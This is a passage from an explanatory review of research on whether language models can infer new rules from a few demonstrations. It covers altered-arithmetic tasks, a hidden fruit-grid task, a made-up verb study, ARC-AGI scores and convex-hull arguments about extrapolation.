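| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 47.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 38.7 | 63.5 |

The scores start near 20% because ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer to about a fifth of the problems. GPT-5, a 2025 model, inferred most of the rules from eight demonstrations. Every other model in the table did better when told the rule than when shown 512 demonstrations, so these models could often apply rules they failed to infer.

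Many of the errors came from staying too close to pretraining rather than to the demonstrations. With few demonstrations, Qwen2.5-72B often gave the answer that would be correct under the usual rule. With more demonstrations, it did this less often, but more often tried to apply the new rule and got it wrong. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics scored 20.4% with 64 demonstrations, compared with 34.7% for the general version.

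Some demonstrations also give little information about the rule. In a sample prompt where the digits 1 and 7 are swapped, one of the two demonstrations is 81 − 1 = 80, which is true in ordinary arithmetic too. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that several rules may fit the demonstrations, and they didn't test people, so it isn't clear how high a perfect learner could score.

To see whether training could teach the general skill, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with low-rank adapters on 2,500 prompts per rule, each with eight demonstrations. When training covered all nine rules, accuracy on new problems rose by 55.1 percentage points for the negation rule but fell by 21.4 points for the digit-swapping rule. They also left one rule at a time out of training and tested the model on it. Accuracy again rose for negation, by 31.3 points, and fell for digit swapping, by 25.5 points. For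 most other rules it rose only slightly or fell. Training on a single rule made the model worse at the others.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the model memorised superficial patterns. Their method of generating data may have encouraged this, because all the training prompts came from one random seed, which also determines details such as which constant to add. If those details hardly varied, the model could learn them directly and ignore the demonstrations. Negation has no such detail to memorise, which may partly explain why it transferred.

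### A map hidden in a list of fruit

An invented task avoids the conflict with an old habit. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed fruits on a hidden grid and gave models a list of 48 to 80 fruits produced by wandering from one neighbour to the next. After the list came a few pairs of fruits that illustrated a move, and the model had to make the same move from another fruit. This grid can be worked out from one of their prompts:

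```
prune   plum     tomato     ?
pear    berry    cucumber   banana
lemon   lime     cherry     fig
peach   citrus   apple      strawberry
```

The pairs include "lime, fig" and "lemon, cherry", so the move is two places to the right. The query is "pear" and the answer is "cucumber". In the list, pear only ever appears next to lemon, so the model has to combine several facts to find what lies to its right. (The list never reaches the fruit in the top right corner.)

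Earlier work had found that models failed at this task. Matsutani and colleagues put complete solved examples before the query, each with its own list and a different arrangement of fruits, so copying an answer from them wouldn't help. Given 32 of these examples, GPT-6.1-Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored above 80% with reasoning turned off and replies limited to 16 tokens.

Some of the improvement came from elimination. On this grid, the six pairs use up 12 fruits and the query is a thirteenth, so a model that notices the pattern can guess among the remaining three. To measure this effect, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the query's list, which removes the information about neighbours. Accuracy hardly fell for Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so they had relied heavily on elimination. It fell clearly for GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models, so they must have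 been using the map.

The demonstrations don't seem to have helped the models build the map. A simple classifier could tell which fruits were neighbours from the Qwen3 models' internal states just as well without demonstrations. But deleting this information did more harm, relative to deleting an equal amount of unrelated information, when the prompt contained 16 demonstrations. This held for all 15 combinations of model and map, and the difference was statistically significant for 12. A model can therefore work out the structure of a new problem and still need demonstrations to use it.

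### People and models with a made-up verb

Few of these studies tested people on the same task as the models. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) did, using the made-up verb "blorked". Participants learned from active sentences which nouns could blork and which could be blorked. The study then tested whether they would put the same nouns in the right places in passive sentences, such as "The ___ has been blorked by the ___".

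In the first experiment, the subjects were all white things and the objects were all red things. No English verb works like this, so guessing a familiar meaning would not help. The second experiment used buildings and vehicles, which fit a few uncommon verbs such as "house". In each experiment, the 40 people in the analysis were about as accurate on passive sentences as on active ones. All the language models were reliably less accurate on the passives.

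The third experiment tested only the models, using sentences in which people were the subjects and drinks the objects, as with "sip" or "gulp". BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, now did about equally well on both kinds of sentence, and Llama 3.2 1B did better on the passives. GPT-2, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 2.8B still did worse on the passives. Wilson and Frank conclude that models generalise through similarity to known verbs, while people can also use grammatical form alone.

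The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, so the contrast may not hold for current models. Wilson and Frank taught all the models the verb through fine-tuning rather than by putting the active sentences in a prompt, although prompting worked better in Lampinen and colleagues' reversal tests. The human results leave out 16 of 56 people in the first experiment and 22 of 62 in the second, mostly because they hadn't learned the active pattern well enough. That is reasonable for a study of transfer, but it means the results cover only people who learned the active pattern.

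### ARC-AGI

The best-known test of learning new rules from a few demonstrations is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. In this one, numbers stand for colours:

```
0 0 5      3 3 3
0 5 0  ->  4 4 4
5 0 0      2 2 2

0 0 5      3 3 3
0 0 5  ->  3 3 3
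0 0 5      3 3 3

0 0 5
5 0 0  ->  ?
0 5 0
```

The position of the 5 determines the colour of its row, so the answer has rows of 3, 2 and 4. This puzzle is easy because the first demonstration shows every kind of row. Harder puzzles combine several rules.

People do well on these puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, and at least two of them solved it. The 100% human score for ARC-AGI-2 is therefore a group result, and one person would usually score lower.

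ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, has no demonstrations. The solver enters a small game without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend on how efficiently the solver acts compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it originally used the second-best person as the standard, but revised this because a single unlucky choice early in a game could decide most of a player's score.

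| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, 2025 | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, 2026 (Fields Model) | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best competition entry, 2026 (Tufa Labs) | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's set-up | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider's set-up | 100% |

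The 2026 competition results and the score for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The best entry of 2025 cost $0.20 per puzzle. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per puzzle and that human testers received $5 per puzzle plus an attendance fee. GPT-6 Astra's run with the standard set-up cost $26,000 in total, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

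The two GPT-6 Astra scores that EconoTimes (2026) compares are a reason to interpret failures on such tests cautiously, because the software around a model determines what it can remember from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model's score tripled when the software kept the model's previous reasoning and condensed long histories. The model's weights were the same, so its original low score was partly due to the software.

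High scores on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles are strong evidence that AI systems can infer new rules from a few demonstrations, since the answers weren't available to memorise. But competition entries do more than prompt a model. Faisal reports that the 2026 results drew on symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. One form of adaptation, which Matsutani and colleagues mention, is to fine-tune a model on the puzzle's own demonstrations, holding one back each time as practice. A system can also check a proposed rule against every demonstration before it answers. Someone who wants varied product ideas based on a few examples has no comparable check, so success on ARC-AGI doesn't mean that a model will avoid imitating the examples it is given.

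Partial credit on these puzzles can be misleading, because the correct output often resembles the input. Matsutani and colleagues calculated that copying the input grid gets 51% of the squares right on ARC-AGI-1 and 57% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Inside or outside the examples

Zhao and colleagues describe chain-of-thought reasoning as memorised or "interpolated" patterns. People often say that models can interpolate between their examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. In one dimension, if the examples are 1, 2 and 3, then 2.5 lies between them and 10 lies outside. With more dimensions, the usual boundary is the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the examples with non-negative weights that add up to one.

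Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this boundary is almost useless for modern data. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull of $N$ earlier ones unless

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that the number of examples required also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions for other distributions.

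When inputs have many features, a new input is very unlikely to fall inside the hull of a handful of demonstrations. A point inside the hull must lie between the lowest and highest example values on every feature. With 16 examples and one feature, a new input from the same source meets this condition with probability 15/17. With 100 independent features, the probability of meeting it on all of them is $(15/17)^{100}$, or about four in a million. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers per position.

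Using a trained network's features hardly helps keep test images inside the convex hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues compared 100,000 test images with a million training images, using random subsets of an image network's 512 features. With 10 features, 90% of the test images were inside the hull, but with 30, only 1% were.

These test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a query can be in-distribution and still lie outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made this point. Since models often do well on such inputs, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will generalise. By the hull definition, even a photograph almost identical to a training image can count as extrapolation, so these results don't prove that models extrapolate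 well in the everyday sense.

The hull also doesn't depend on the rule. In the doubling example, 10 is far outside the demonstrated inputs, but a model that has learned to double still answers correctly. A point inside the hull can be as hard as one outside it if the answers change sharply between examples.

The boundary becomes more useful when only a few features affect the answer. With two relevant features and 16 examples, a new input stays within the examples' range on both of them 78% of the time, however many irrelevant features it has. But someone has to know which features matter, and the model has to use only those. Chang and colleagues' coverage avoids this problem because it doesn't measure distance. Li and colleagues' distance measure, which uses the model's representations, was informative even though nearly all of their test prompts would have been outside the hull.
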